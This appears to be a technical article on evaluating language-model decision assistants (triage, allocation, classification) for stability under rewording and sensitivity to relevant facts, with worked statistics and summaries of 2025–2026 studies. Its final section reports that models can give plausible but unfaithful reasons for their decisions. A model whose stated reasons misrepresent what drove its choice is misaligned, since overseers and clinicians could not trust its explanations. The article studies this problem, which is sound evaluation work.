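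The factorial part combined two ages (30 or 70), two drinking habits (one drink a month or five a day) and two states of health (no other major problems, or skin cancer in remission). This gives 8 profiles and 28 pairs. In 19 of the pairs, one patient is at least as well placed on every attribute, so only 9 involve a trade-off. The models and the 289 human participants agreed on the top two and bottom two profiles but differed on the four in between. People generally prioritized age over drinking, while many models did the reverse.

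Several models based every choice on one attribute. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the rare drinker. People also favoured younger patients, but some combinations of heavy drinking and cancer could lead them to choose the older one. A test that varies only one attribute can't detect this difference, because a decision-maker that always follows age and one that gives it some weight both choose the younger of two otherwise identical patients.

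The models were also much more decisive than people. In a set of 14 pairs, 17.3% of human choices differed from the most common human choice, while the corresponding share for the models was between 0.2% and 6.2%. Part of this gap is expected because the human figure comes from many people with different values, and each model figure comes from one model answering repeatedly. But the models also rarely chose to flip a coin when given the option, whereas people did so across most of the pairs. Replacing the coin flip with "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

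Training on 3,960 human decisions helped the models predict what people chose, but helped much less with predicting when people would flip a coin instead of choosing. Qwen 3 14B's accuracy at predicting people's choices rose from 58% to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree trained on the same data. The trained models started to flip coins, but more than 60% of those flips came in cases where the person had made a choice. They also missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

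Dickerson and colleagues used stylised cases, mostly Western participants and models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The human answers measure those participants' preferences, which a hospital may have good reasons to reject. For instance, most participants favoured the young, but a transplant authority might forbid the use of age.

### Details that should not count

To test whether irrelevant detail affects the decision, a tester adds a sentence such as "Her bag is blue" and checks whether the decision changes more often than in the retest baseline. Unlike rewording, this adds a fact, so someone has to confirm that the fact doesn't matter. The sentence about patient A's worried family might matter, because relatives often notice when someone is getting worse. Trying several sentences in different places helps separate the effect of their content from the effect of making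 the note longer.

Swapping demographic markers, such as changing "man, 58" to "woman, 58", works in the same way. Madur wrote ten moral scenarios in three demographic variants each and counted how many scenarios received different verdicts across the variants. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1 was inconsistent on three scenarios and GPT-5.5 on two. With reasoning, each was inconsistent on one, so GPT-5.5 improved by only a single scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were inconsistent on one in both settings. Some variants changed age, occupation or criminal history, which can be relevant to a moral verdict.

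Madur's count doesn't show which group the differences favour. If changing "man" to "woman" changed the triage level of 12 out of 200 patients, six moves up and six down would suggest instability, while one up and eleven down would suggest bias against women. The clinical triage audit treats downward shifts as generally more dangerous, because a patient who needs care may wait too long. Upward shifts are more cautious, but they can take resources from other patients.

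A demographic test also needs to repeat each unchanged case, to show how much a model's answers vary without a swap. The audit submitted 352 cases five times to each of ten models. Seven models gave identical answers every time, so any change after a demographic swap would come from the swap. In one small model, MedGemma-4B-PT, two runs agreed only 28% of the time, so a demographic test on it would mostly measure noise.

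### How strongly choices follow values

Helzner (2026) takes a more abstract approach in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*. Instead of editing cases, he estimates how closely a series of choices follows the values of the options. An option's value $V$ is its expected utility, the average utility of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. Choices follow a softmax with a sensitivity parameter $\alpha$:

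$$P(\text{choose } r) = \frac{e^{\alpha V(r)}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha V(j)}}$$

Consider an insurer's model that picks which claim to send to two investigators. Suppose the utility is 0 if neither agrees that the claim deserved investigation, 0.6 if one does and 1 if both do. If the probabilities of these outcomes are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for one claim and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 for another, their values are

$$0.3(0.6) + 0.5 = 0.68 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.3(0.6) + 0.4 = 0.58.$$

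With two options, only the difference matters, and the probability of choosing the better claim is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.10\,\alpha}}.$$

This is 50% at $\alpha = 0$, 55% at $\alpha = 2$ and 99.3% at $\alpha = 50$. Doubling all the utilities and halving $\alpha$ would give the same probabilities, so the scale of the utilities has to be fixed. Even with a fixed scale, values of $\alpha$ from tasks with different outcomes are not comparable.

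Helzner applied the method to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using 30 insurance claims and 30 gambles on urns whose contents were partly unknown. Each model made about 300 choices at each of five sampling temperatures. For GPT-4o, $\alpha$ fell as the temperature rose. On the gambles, the median estimate fell from 110 at temperature 0 to 52 at 1.5. For two gambles whose values differ by 0.02, this drop lowers the chance of choosing the better one from 90% to 74%. A higher sampling temperature flattens a softmax in much the same way as a lower $\alpha$, so this result is better evidence that the method works than that GPT-4o behaves surprisingly.

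The results for Claude were inconclusive. On the insurance task, the experiment could reliably detect only declines of about 36 or more per unit of temperature, and GPT-4o's decline was about 25. Claude might therefore have responded as strongly as GPT-4o without the experiment detecting it.

A more important limit is that nobody knew the models' beliefs or utilities. Helzner estimated them from the same choices as $\alpha$, and those choices were barely enough to separate their effects from that of $\alpha$. A model that ignored signs of fraud and always picked the largest claim could still get a high $\alpha$, because its choices would consistently follow some set of values. The estimate of $\alpha$ also covers a whole pipeline, in which the model first writes an assessment of each option and then chooses among the assessments. So although a low $\alpha$ is a reason to look for noise somewhere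 in the pipeline, we can't conclude from a high $\alpha$ that the model responds to the right facts.

### Protecting someone who is not in danger

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) finds a case of misplaced sensitivity in current models. Its test, ProtectionBench, has 285 prompts in which one event affects both a person or animal at little risk and an object about to be damaged. In one prompt, a Labrador is standing in five centimetres of clean water when an e-reader falls in beside it. The model must say whether it would first lead the dog out or pick up the e-reader, and the other stays in the water for another minute.

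Two sets of ten control prompts change the facts. In the neutral set, a sturdy object replaces the living subject. In the reverse set, the subject is in real danger and the object is safe or faces milder damage. The table gives results for four human raters and for five of the nine models at their lowest reasoning setting.

| | Main: low-risk subject first | Neutral: sturdier object first | Reverse: object before endangered subject | Main prompts with mixed answers over four runs |
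|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| MiniMax M3 | 44% | 7.5% | 0% | 75% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 47% | 0% | 2.5% | 69% |
| Jev 1.13 | 79% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Human raters | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The controls show that the models can compare physical damage and will protect a subject in danger. If the models err, it is by giving too much weight to the mere presence of a living being, though Li and colleagues don't treat saving the object as the morally correct answer. The humans' 0% also partly reflects how scenes were selected, since the screening considered whether reviewers would handle the object first. Because the benchmark doesn't vary the size of the loss, it can't show how valuable an object would have to be before a model left the dog for a minute, which a series of objects of increasing value could test.

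Li and colleagues then took eight scenes with frequent subject-first choices and asked the models about each risk separately before asking for the decision. Jev wrongly rated the object low-risk in 39 of 64 conversations and chose the subject in all 39. When it rated the object high-risk, it chose the object in 23 of 25. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-27B ranked the risks correctly in all 64 conversations but still chose the subject in 37. Better information about water damage would therefore probably help Jev but not Qwen.

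In Qwen models, a general rule seems to compete with the facts. When Li and colleagues inserted a sentence putting people or animals before property into the reasoning of four models, subject-first choices rose by 19 to 38 percentage points. A reminder of the actual risks shifted choices towards the object by at most 5 points. In three Qwen models, removing such rules where they had occurred naturally in the reasoning lowered subject-first choices by 10 to 15 points. The preference doesn't seem to come from safety training alone, because two smaller Qwen models already chose the subject 28% and 33% of the time before any post-training, and didn't do so reliably more often afterwards.

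### Finding the relevant facts in a full description

Most of these tests present the relevant facts in a sentence or two with little else around them, whereas a triage note or a housing file is messier. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this difference matters. The study asked six models and a group of ordinary people to identify the morally relevant features of 12 published scenarios, and then of 12 new ones that hid those features among irrelevant details. Nearly 600 non-expert assessors per experiment judged pairs of answers.

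On the published scenarios, four of the six models were better than the humans at identifying relevant features, and none was significantly worse. On the new scenarios, none was better, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 were significantly worse. The differences were modest. For example, Claude's score of −0.35 in log-odds means assessors would prefer its answer to the human one about 41% of the time.

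Kilov and colleagues tested six models, all now old, and compared each model's first answer with the best of several human answers to each scenario, which gave the human answers an advantage. Professional philosophers did no better than other people, which may mean that the assessors' preferences are a weak measure of moral skill. The published scenarios may also have appeared in the models' training data, so familiarity could explain part of the drop.

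A clinical study suggests a similar weakness when information arrives in stages. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) concludes that language models in sequential triage rely too heavily on the chief complaint, the reason the patient gives for coming in. Patient B's place in the queue would then depend largely on "asthma, wheezing", and a dangerously low oxygen reading later would change it too little.

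A hospital can check whether a model misses a low oxygen reading in longer text by making the same edit to the reading in a bare list of vital signs and in a nurse's full note. If the score changes for the list but not for the note, the model can use the reading but fails to pick it out of the text.

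## Measuring stability and sensitivity together

A tester has to measure stability and sensitivity on the same assistant, with the same readout and settings, because an assistant can do perfectly on one and fail on the other. For example, an assistant that calls every patient urgent is perfectly stable but ignores relevant facts, while one that changes its answer whenever any word changes never overlooks a relevant fact but also reacts to irrelevant wording.

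*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures both stability and sensitivity in seven language models that judge whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. It reports $S$, the share of harmless edits that leave the verdict unchanged, and $R$, the share of meaningful edits that change it. The average of $S$ and $R$ is 0.5 both for a judge that never changes its verdict ($S = 1$, $R = 0$) and for one that always changes it ($S = 0$, $R = 1$).

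A single number can distinguish a valid judge from a broken one, so the paper slightly overstates its case in arguing that none can. The harmonic mean, $2SR/(S+R)$, is 0 for both of these judges and 1 for a perfect one. But a single number doesn't show which kind of fault a judge has. A judge with $S = 0.95$ and $R = 0.60$ gets the same harmonic mean as one with $S = 0.60$ and $R = 0.95$, although the first overlooks facts and the second overreacts to wording.

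Comparing two judges also requires care, because moving the cut-off on a graded score can raise one rate while lowering the other. Suppose that at their default cut-offs, assistant X has $S = 0.80$ and $R = 0.90$, and assistant Y has $S = 0.98$ and $R = 0.60$. X is more sensitive at these cut-offs, but Y would be better on both rates if a different cut-off gave it $S = 0.85$ and $R = 0.92$. Chen and colleagues therefore asked every judge for a score, applied the cut-offs themselves and compared the judges at similar values of $S$.

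Where $S$ was at least 0.90, harmless edits changed 5.5% of the judges' verdicts ($S = 0.945$) and meaningful edits changed 31.9% ($R = 0.319$). The judges therefore responded to meaning but missed about two thirds of the changes that human annotators considered decisive. They noticed edits that made a claim cover more situations 12 percentage points more often than edits that made it sound more certain.

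### Definitions with and without a tolerance

Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, put both requirements into one definition. What has to stay fixed in their version is the user's intent, meaning what the user wants from the model. In triage, this corresponds roughly to the case. Let $\tau(p)$ be the intent behind prompt $p$, and let $\pi(\cdot \mid p)$ be the probability distribution of the model's answers to it. For every pair of prompts $p$ and $p'$:

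- Consistency: if $\tau(p) = \tau(p')$, then $\pi(\cdot \mid p) = \pi(\cdot \mid p')$.
- Sensitivity: if $\tau(p) \neq \tau(p')$, then $\pi(\cdot \mid p) \neq \pi(\cdot \mid p')$.

Under a literal reading of the requirements, a model would fail if one wording of a prompt made it write "3" slightly more often than "three". A relaxed version adds an evaluator, who decides which prompts share an intent and assigns a value to each answer. The requirements then apply to the distribution of these values, $\pi_V$. For a triage assistant, the value could be the urgency level stated in its answer.

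Exact equality is still too much to ask of any real model, so the last version adds a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a distance $d$ between distributions:

$$\tau(p) = \tau(p') \;\Rightarrow\; d\bigl(\pi_V(\cdot \mid p), \pi_V(\cdot \mid p')\bigr) \le \varepsilon$$

$$\tau(p) \neq \tau(p') \;\Rightarrow\; d\bigl(\pi_V(\cdot \mid p), \pi_V(\cdot \mid p')\bigr) > \varepsilon$$

The sensitivity requirement suits triage poorly. If the answer is yes or no, $d$ can be the difference in the probability of "yes". With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a model can tell apart at most 20 cases, because 21 probabilities that are all more than 0.05 apart don't fit between 0 and 1. An emergency department may have forty people waiting, and two of them may be equally ill, in which case the model shouldn't have to tell them apart.

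Kunievsky and Evans avoid part of this problem by defining intent by the answers the user wants. A question about a fair coin and one about the sign of a random number have the same intent, because both should get each of their two possible answers half the time. By the same logic, two patients who should get the same answer count as one case. But someone has to know which answer each patient should get. A practical test uses pairs of patients whose answers should clearly differ, and leaves out pairs that experts can't tell apart.

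The definition also does not cover direction. An assistant that reversed the urgency of every patient would satisfy the definition just as well as a correct one, so directional tests are still necessary.

### Splitting the variation

A definition only says whether a model passes. To measure how close it comes, Kunievsky and Evans ask how much of the variation in a model's answers comes from each possible source. If $v$ is the value of an answer, $c$ the case and $w$ the wording, the total variance splits exactly into three parts:

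$$\operatorname{Var}(v) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_c\bigl(E[v \mid c]\bigr)}_{\text{case}} + \underbrace{E_c\bigl[\operatorname{Var}_w(E[v \mid c, w])\bigr]}_{\text{wording}} + \underbrace{E_{c,w}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(v \mid c, w)\bigr]}_{\text{chance}}$$

Dividing each part by the total gives three shares that add up to 1. The paper calls them intent sensitivity (the share from the case), articulation sensitivity (the share from the wording) and model uncertainty. A good decision model has high intent sensitivity and articulation sensitivity near zero.

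Suppose the assistant answers either "treat now", which counts as 1, or "wait", which counts as 0, and the program draws the answer at random from the model's probabilities. The probabilities of "treat now" are:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Patient A** | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| **Patient B** | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The overall average is 0.5, so the total variance is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. Each patient's average lies 0.3 from the overall average, which gives a case variance of $0.3^2 = 0.09$. Each wording lies 0.1 from its patient's average, which gives a wording variance of $0.1^2 = 0.01$. An answer with probability $p$ has a variance of $p(1-p)$, so the chance variance is the average of 0.09, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.09, which is 0.15. Dividing each variance by the total gives shares of 0.36 for the case, 0.04 for wording and 0.60 for chance.

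These shares depend heavily on the readout. If the program always takes the more probable answer, A gets "treat now" and B gets "wait" under both wordings, and the case share is 1. If it uses the probability as a score, the shares are 0.90 for the case, 0.10 for wording and 0 for chance. A tester therefore has to calculate the shares for the output that the hospital will use.

Kunievsky and Evans also combine the shares into an index, the harmonic mean of the case share (here 0.36) and the case's part of the variation not due to chance (here $0.36/0.40 = 0.90$). The result is 0.51. If a model hardly responded to anything, the second quantity could still be high, but the low case share would pull the index down.

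The tolerance $\varepsilon$ limits the wording share. Kunievsky and Evans show that if the answers to any two wordings of a case differ by at most $\varepsilon$, measured in standard deviations of the answers and with a suitable distance, the wording share is at most $\varepsilon^2/2$. In the example, the answers differ by 0.2 between wordings and the standard deviation is 0.5, so $\varepsilon = 0.4$ and the limit is 0.08. The limit can be halved to $\varepsilon^2/4$, because numbers within an interval of length $\varepsilon$ can't have a larger variance than that. The wording share in the example equals this tighter limit, 0.04.

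Wording can account for a small share of the total variance and still have a large effect on a few people. If the model's output for one patient in fifty moves between 0.9 and 0.1 depending on the wording, and doesn't change with the wording for anyone else, the wording share is only about 0.013 when the total variance is 0.25. A hospital should look at the worst cases as well as the share.

For answers such as "house", "shelter" and "refer", which have no natural numbers, the paper replaces variance with entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an answer is. The case share is the part of the entropy that disappears when the case is known, and the wording share is the further part that disappears when the wording is known too. For patients A and B, the case share is 0.278, the wording share is 0.047, and the remainder is 0.675. These differ from the variance shares, so a report has to state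 which method it used.

### The back-translation experiment

Kunievsky and Evans tested the method on questions that ask for an estimate, such as how many kilocalories an adult burns in an hour of walking. They had GPT-4.1 write 24 questions in each of five domains: transport, personal finance, health and nutrition, logistics, and social planning. Each question had 12 versions with different intents, such as asking about swimming or gardening instead of walking.

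GPT-4.1 reworded each question by translating it through two other languages and back into English. One of the two was always Chinese, Japanese or Arabic, because these languages differ enough from English to encourage new phrasing. GPT-4.1 also checked that the meaning had not changed. It produced 500 candidates per question, and the researchers kept the ten that differed most from one another. They then collected 25 answers to each combination of intent and wording.

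Two people then checked 200 of the paraphrases and accepted 95% and 91%. Both accepted 175, so at least one of them did not accept the other 12.5%. Choosing the most dissimilar candidates may also favour those whose meaning has changed. Some of the measured wording effect is therefore probably a response to small differences in meaning. The paper argues that this affects all the models alike and should matter less for comparisons between them.

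The five models were Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B. The case share was about 20% for the two smaller Llama models and about 50% for the other three. It rose unevenly with model size. Gemma 12B's share was close to that of Llama 70B, which has almost six times as many parameters. Llama 70B had the highest case share in health and transport, and Gemma 27B had the highest in the other three domains.

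The larger models also reacted more to wording. The small Llama models' answers varied mostly by chance, so other influences could account for little of the variation. In the worst example shown, Gemma 27B estimated how many hours a month a city department spends coordinating events. Some wordings gave answers of around 40 hours and others well over 100, and wording accounted for 69% of the variation.

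All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a model bought by a hospital in 2026 would behave. The questions also asked for guesses with no known answer, so chance could affect the responses much more than it would affect a triage level.

A smaller test in the same paper is closer to a real decision. The five models approved or refused loans for 12 invented applicants, using ten wordings of the bank's instructions. Chance again dominated the small Llama models' decisions. Llama 70B responded strongly to the applicant's profile, but some wordings also visibly shifted its decisions about the same applicant.

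### The choice of cases

The shares depend on the set of cases as well as the model. Suppose the tester keeps the same model but replaces patient B with a patient whose probabilities of "treat now" are 0.8 and 0.6. Wording still moves the probability by 0.2 for both patients. But the patients' averages are now 0.8 and 0.7, so the case share drops from 36% to 1.3%. The wording share rises from 4% to 5.3%, and chance makes up the remaining 93.3%.

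A vendor can therefore raise the case share by testing on cases that differ widely in urgency, such as heart attacks and sprained ankles. A hospital gets a more useful figure by testing on a random sample of its own notes, with separate results for patients of similar urgency. It should also report the change in probability (here 0.2) next to the shares. Kunievsky and Evans deliberately chose the harder kind of test, with questions that were identical except for one key element.

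Too few runs also distort the shares. With five runs per wording, chance makes the observed frequencies differ between wordings even when the true probabilities are equal. In the original example, calculating directly from these frequencies would give an average wording variance of 0.025 instead of the true 0.01. With 25 runs, it would give 0.013. Kunievsky and Evans correct for this with a statistical model that estimates the noise separately, and their average shares hardly changed when they used only 5 of the 25 answers.

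### Decisions near a threshold

Flips occur mostly among patients close to a cut-off, because a small shift can change the decision only when the options' scores are close. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves this for image classifiers, where a flip requires the competing options' scores to shift by a combined total of at least the original gap between them.

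In *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026) tested current decision models by rewriting tables without changing their content, for instance by reordering the columns or writing each row as sentences. They counted the decisions that changed under at least one of six types of rewrite, and used the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence.

| Classifying table rows | All decisions changed | Most confident quarter changed |
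|---|---|---|
| Jev | 33.8% | 0.9% |
| Clef | 31.7% | 1.4% |
| Kev-27B | 32.2% | 3.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 39.6% | 1.8% |

For Jev, this means roughly 45% of the less confident decisions changed. Average performance changed much less, because the borderline decisions were right about as often as they were wrong. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) likewise found that six language models answering questions in French switched from correct to wrong answers most often in the quarter of cases with the smallest gap between the two leading answers.

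High confidence protects a decision only against small shifts. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the order of the options, GPT-6 Luna Decisions changed 23% of its classifications. It changed 14% of the classifications that had a probability of at least 0.8. At least 92% of all changes were to the option now listed first. Repeating identical requests would not have revealed this order effect, because the model always gave the same decision.

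Such one-sided flips differ from random variation. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026), on models that read both images and text, describes the effect of irrelevant text on a model's margin as linear. If $m_0$ is the original margin in favour of "yes", the new margin is about $a m_0 + b$, so the decision threshold moves from $m_0 = 0$ to $m_0 = -b/a$. With $a = 1$ and $b = -0.3$, every "yes" with a margin below 0.3 becomes "no", and no answer changes the other way. A developer who knows about such a shift can correct for it, which isn't possible with random variation.

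Some instability near the cut-off is unavoidable. Suppose urgency depends only on systolic blood pressure, and a hospital wants a small difference in pressure to make only a small difference to the answer, say at most 0.04 in probability per point. It also wants the assistant to be decisive, with a probability of "immediate" that is always below 0.1 or above 0.9. These requirements conflict, because going from 0.1 to 0.9 takes at least $0.8/0.04 = 20$ points of pressure, and the assistant is indecisive about everyone in that range. A steeper response shortens the range. A hard threshold at 90 removes it, but then patients with readings of 89 and 91 get opposite answers, although the cuff may not measure that precisely.

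This conflict comes from having to turn a continuous quantity into two answers, so better training can't remove it. A third answer, "ask a doctor", replaces one boundary with two, and a patient's answer can still flip at either. But a flip between "immediate" and "ask a doctor" is much less serious than one between "immediate" and "wait". *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) gives an idea of the benefit for medical models that read images. Keeping only the 80% of answers with the lowest entropy reduced the flip rate under rewording from 12.1% to 5.7%, and the error rate from 8.6% to 3.3%.

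### What counts as a small change

A related conflict arose earlier in image recognition. For years, researchers trained classifiers to ignore any change to an image below a certain size, so that attackers couldn't fool them by altering a few pixels. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed that this training could make classifiers ignore changes that matter, such as a change of 20 pixels that can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5.

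One digit classifier came with a proof that it would stay at least 87% accurate if no pixel changed by more than a set amount. Tramèr and colleagues edited 50 images by hand within that limit so that people would see a different digit. The classifier agreed with people on only 12% of the edited images. The proof was correct, but it assumed that edits of this size never change the right answer. Across a range of models, those trained to withstand larger changes did worse on such images.

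The trade-off between stability and sensitivity came from measuring the size of changes by pixel differences, which are a poor guide to meaning. A perfect classifier would be both stable and sensitive. But Tramèr and colleagues also prove that finding a measure of distance that always matches human labels is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Training the models on changes that really are harmless, such as slight rotations, helped but did not solve the problem.

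In text, deleting "not" from "inhaler has not helped" reverses the meaning, while a complete rewrite may change nothing of substance. Training an assistant to ignore all one-word edits will therefore make it worse at triage. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) tested the frontier models of the time on 50 programming problems and found that they often ignored edits that changed the meaning, such as "max" becoming "min", just as they ignored harmless ones. Models that did this would have scored well on a stability measure based on the number of changed words.

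### A pass or fail test

A hospital deciding whether to use an assistant should write down its limits before it sees any results. For example, it could require that rewording the notes changes the decision for fewer than 5% of patients, and that the assistant misses fewer than 5% of clearly decisive changes in the facts. The limits should depend on how much harm a wrong place in the queue can do. The hospital should also fix the notes and edits in advance, above all the proportion of borderline patients, because a test without borderline patients is easy to pass.

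The assistant has to pass both parts. Chen and colleagues go further and treat $R$ as uninterpretable if $S$ is below a preset minimum, because a judge that changes its verdict at random will also change it after many meaningful edits.

Suppose the assistant gives repeatable answers and the tester rewords one note for each of $n$ patients. If the true flip rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no flips at all would be $0.95^n$. The tester wants this chance to be at most 5%, so

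$$0.95^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4.$$

With 59 independent patients and no flips, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the flip rate is below 5%. To show that it is below 1%, the tester would need 299 patients and no flips.

A test that allows no flips is harsh on good assistants. One with a true flip rate of 1% still has a 45% chance of at least one flip among 59 patients. Allowing a few flips in a larger sample gives the same protection against bad assistants and rejects fewer good ones:

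| Flips allowed | Patients needed | Chance that an assistant with a 1% flip rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% |

The same numbers apply to the sensitivity part, with missed changes in place of flips. The tester has to choose the row in advance, because starting with 59 patients and adding more whenever a flip appears would make the test too easy to pass.

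#### Several wordings of the same patient

Ten rewordings for each of six patients make 60 comparisons, but they don't replace 59 different patients. If an assistant's decision about a patient is borderline, several of the rewordings will probably flip it. If all ten always agreed, the test would have only six independent results, and seeing no flips would rule out only flip rates above 39%.

In less extreme cases, a common approximation divides the number of comparisons by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of wordings per patient and $\rho$ is the correlation between flips of the same patient. With 200 patients, five wordings each and $\rho = 0.5$, the 1,000 comparisons are equivalent to about 333 independent ones. The simplest safe approach is to count each patient once and record a failure if any wording flips the decision, though this measures the worst case over those wordings.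 To estimate an average rate, the tester can instead use a bootstrap that repeatedly resamples whole patients, keeping all their wordings together.

#### Subtracting the retest baseline

A test that allows no flips is unfair if the assistant's answers vary on identical input. If 2% of answers change when the same input is repeated, an assistant completely unaffected by wording would show no flips across 59 patients only 30% of the time. The limit should then apply to the difference between the flip rate on reworded input and the flip rate on identical input.

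In the example from the beginning, rewording changed 14 of 200 decisions and resubmission changed 4, a difference of 5 percentage points. Suppose the decisions for three patients changed both times, so 11 changed only after rewording and one only after resubmission. The 95% interval for the difference then runs from about 1.7 to 8.3 points. Wording clearly has an effect, but the sample is too small to show whether that effect is above or below a limit of 5 points. The assistant therefore hasn't passed, and the hospital needs to test it on more patients before deciding.

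The baseline can also show that a model is less sensitive to a prompt change than it appears. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Luna at temperature 1 and found that 14% of its classifications changed when they changed how the worked examples in the prompt were presented. Nearly as many changed when they repeated an identical request.

#### Planning the retest

Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Decision Support with LLMs*, offer a method for planning the retest itself, which they took from research on human raters. Repeated runs of one model play the part of several raters, and the number of cases needed is

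$$n = \frac{z^2 C}{E^2},$$

where $E$ is the acceptable margin of error, $z$ depends on the confidence level, and $C$ comes from published tables for the chosen measure of agreement and number of runs. Halving the margin of error therefore takes four times as many cases.

The researchers aimed for a margin of 0.10 and 90% confidence with two possible answers. With five runs per case, simple percentage agreement needed 847 cases. Two measures that correct for agreement by chance needed 216 and 1,317, and they chose the largest number to be safe. Nine runs per case would have reduced the number of cases to 1,031 but increased the number of requests from 6,585 to 9,279.

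These numbers are much larger than 59 because the formula allows for any level of agreement, including a poor one, whereas the zero-flip test only checks whether flips are rare. The formula is also cautious. In the study, 14 models, all now old, classified 1,350 financial news articles as positive or negative, and even the least consistent model's agreement had an interval of only about ±0.02. That model, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, gave the same answer all five times for 76% of articles at temperature zero, and the most consistent, Gemma 3 27B, did so for 98%.

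The study also shows why a test plan needs a rule for invalid answers. About 2.4% of the answers were neither "positive" nor "negative". If a model answers "positive" twice and gives three invalid answers, its agreement is 100% if the tester drops the invalid ones and 40% if the tester counts them against the model. In an emergency department, an unusable answer leaves a patient without a level, so the stricter count seems right.

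#### Comparing models and retesting after updates

Testing many models makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck. If each of seven bad assistants has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 30%. Megahed and colleagues tighten their confidence level with the Šidák correction, which keeps the overall chance of an error at the chosen level. With seven candidates, the correction raises the number of patients needed for the zero-flip test from 59 to 96.

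After a change to the model, prompt or readout, the tester should repeat both parts with the same limits. Comparing the old and new versions on identical notes also helps, because both can pass and still rank many patients differently. Keeping the old notes makes this comparison possible, but developers who have seen them may tune the assistant to them. The hospital should therefore keep some notes secret and add new ones for each test.

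## Whether stated reasons match the decision

An assistant can pass both parts of such a test and still give wrong reasons for its decisions. In the triage example, it cited patient A's blood pressure, but it had put him first because of the sentence about his worried family. A doctor would accept blood pressure as a reason, so the explanation is *plausible*, but it isn't *faithful* to how the assistant made the decision.

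### How a good reason can play no part in a choice

If a program prompts a language model for a decision and then for a reason, the model generates the reason as a continuation of a text that already contains the note and the answer. It learned in training how such texts usually continue. Doctors who justify urgent care write about blood pressure and rarely about worried relatives. "Dangerously low blood pressure" is therefore a likely continuation after patient A's note and the answer "immediate", even if the sentence about his family caused the model to choose that answer.

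While the model writes the reason, it can still use intermediate results from its earlier processing of the note and the answer, and these may reflect what drove the decision. But training mostly rewards text that resembles good human writing or that raters like, and raters can't see whether a stated reason is the real one.

People also give reasons that can't have driven their choices. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, and sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice the swap, and many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

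Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, distinguishes between predicting a decision, producing a rationale for it and explaining it. Wang discusses language models as accounts of human decisions, but the distinction also applies to a model's own decisions. For example, ambulance patients tend to have worse vital signs, so a program might correctly predict that the assistant will rate most of them "immediate". But the assistant never uses the means of arrival, so "she came by ambulance" would be a false explanation of its rating.

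### Stated and inferred drivers

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) compares the reason a model states for a choice with one inferred from its other choices. Models chose between two options, each described by four attributes at a low, medium or high level. The options were drugs in one set of problems, and public policies or software in the others. For drugs, the attributes were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the model had to pick the drug that would most improve a patient's five-year outcome. Each option was better on at least one attribute, so every problem involved a trade-off. The model answered with a letter and the most important attribute for that choice, such as "A. Safety."

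The researchers used 400 problems per theme to infer how each model weighed the attributes, and another 100 to test the inferred weights. They presented each problem with the attributes in two orders and with both assignments of the letters A and B, and ran each version three times. They tested four fairly small models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B), each in a "thinking" and a "non-thinking" setting.

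To infer the weights, they coded the levels as −1, 0 and 1 and fitted a logistic regression to the choices. If $d_f$ is A's level on attribute $f$ minus B's, and $p$ is the probability of choosing A, then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f.$$

Each product $\beta_f d_f$ is the contribution of one attribute, positive if it favours A and negative if it favours B. The driver is the attribute that contributes most towards the option the regression predicts.

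Suppose $\beta_0 = 0$ and the weights are as follows (the case and the weights are invented):

| Attribute | Drug A | Drug B | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | high | medium | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Safety | low | medium | −1 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| Durability | high | low | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Adherence | medium | high | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

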